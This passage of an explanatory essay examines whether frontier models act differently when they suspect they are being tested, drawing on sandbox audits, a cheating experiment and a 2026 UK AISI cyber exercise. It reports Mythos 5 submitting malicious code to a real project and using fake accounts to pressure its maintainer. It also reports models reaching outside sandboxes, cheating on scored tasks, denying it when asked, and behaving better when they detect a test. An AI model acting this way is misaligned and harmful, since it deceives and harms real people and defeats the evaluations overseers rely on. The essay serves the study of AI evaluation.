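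The comparison between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 is better evidence for improved conduct. Suspicion affected their choices about equally often in the audits, yet unauthorised use in the sandbox fell by nearly 90% or more. Recent models also still reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, which they probably would not have done if they had recognised the whole scenario as a trap. But a model might have become suspicious only when it found a conveniently placed password.

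Developers would learn more by changing how strongly the model suspects it is being tested while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind on a task that tempted models to cheat. (Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.) In some runs, peralice added one line at the start to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

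| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated about 40% less than the older one without the line, and 87% less with it. This suggests that its behavior had improved, but that an obvious test would greatly exaggerate the improvement. Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in the scoring of a standard programming task that peralice gave it.

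peralice did the experiment in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative. They come from a single environment, chosen because the added line seemed most likely to reveal an effect. The line may also have told the model what the testers cared about. To separate this from test recognition, a researcher could add a different line that forbids shortcuts without mentioning a benchmark. If that line had the same effect on both models as the original one, Fable 5.2 might simply be better at taking hints.

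Anthropic instructs Claude in its guidelines to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema objects that the company publishes how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test, but little about how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. The sandbox test could measure this effect if Anthropic ran every scenario with and without clues that it was a test. 杨 reports that Anthropic warns against reading the rates as the probability of misconduct in ordinary use.

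### Fake accounts in a government test

In July 2026 AISI gave models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

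Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs under these conditions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs across all models, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The fake accounts were meant to mislead a particular person, so they were closer to the poker player's bluff than to a spam program's disguise. But Mythos 5 also called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They replayed the task from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, without internet access, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence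 that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

When asked directly after about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even after 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm.

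Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been confused, it should have made some mistakes in the other direction. The researchers suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which a model accepts bad arguments that allow it to continue with its task.

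Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in these replays. Improvements in Anthropic's training may explain this. Järviniemi and colleagues think the difference "may be partially explained" by Opus 5.5 suspecting more often that its alignment was being tested, since models that suspected this generally didn't attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation matters more.

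The effect of suspicion depends on what the model suspects. A model that infers its targets are imaginary may attack them, while one that infers its behaviour is being checked may hold back. In July, Mythos 5 used the idea of a test to justify an attack, which is nearly the reverse of conditional behaviour.

OpenAI's models also provide evidence against any simple trend. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and used fake identities to deceive developers. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. It evidently still attacked in simulations despite being good at recognising them.

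To find out why Opus 5.5 held back, AISI could test it and Mythos 5 on versions of the task that differ only in how much they resemble an alignment test. If Opus 5.5 starts to attack as the signs of a test disappear, it had been recognising the test. If it still refuses when its reasoning and internal activity show no suspicion, its conduct has improved. Looking only at the existing runs in which it voiced no suspicion would be less reliable, because those runs may differ in other ways and a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

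### Whether rivalry is needed

OpenAI and Anthropic compete, which gives each company a reason to train models that finish long tasks without help and to release them quickly. But competition did not force them to make the same choice about safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in August when OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety and Anthropic insisted that it didn't need to slow down.

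The behaviour in the July test has simpler explanations. Cyber Daily reports that AISI found a configuration mistake had left some tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more creative and less acceptable methods. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and earlier incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A government laboratory with no customers could produce all of these by rewarding a model for finishing tasks without carefully checking how it did so.

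Cheating is also not limited to one company's models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. If the models had been competing for the same customers, rivalry could explain this shared behavior, but so could similar training on scored tasks.

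Greater capability may be enough to explain why models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, even if no customer prefers models that recognise tests. A model that is better at noticing inconsistencies in a customer's accounts should also be better at noticing that a simulated company has no history, or that a password is in an unlikely place. cheema likewise attributes the increase to general improvements in AI.

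Commercial competition might still contribute to deception in ways these incidents can't reveal. In El and Zou's experiment, training on customers' choices made some kinds of misrepresentation more common. A developer that trains agents on websites that block them could also reward the agents for disguising themselves. Nothing in the 2026 incidents shows that either happened to the models involved. A researcher could test the effect of training on customers' preferences by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for finishing them correctly and the other for results customers prefer, and comparing how often each misreports its work.

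Rivalry may affect the tests more than the models. A company that fears losing customers to a competitor's new model may spend less time testing its own, or settle for a test that the model can tell apart from ordinary use. If so, testing periods will probably get shorter after a rival's launch, and more faults will probably turn up after release. Developers could publish how long they tested each model and which version they tested, so that outsiders could check whether this is happening.
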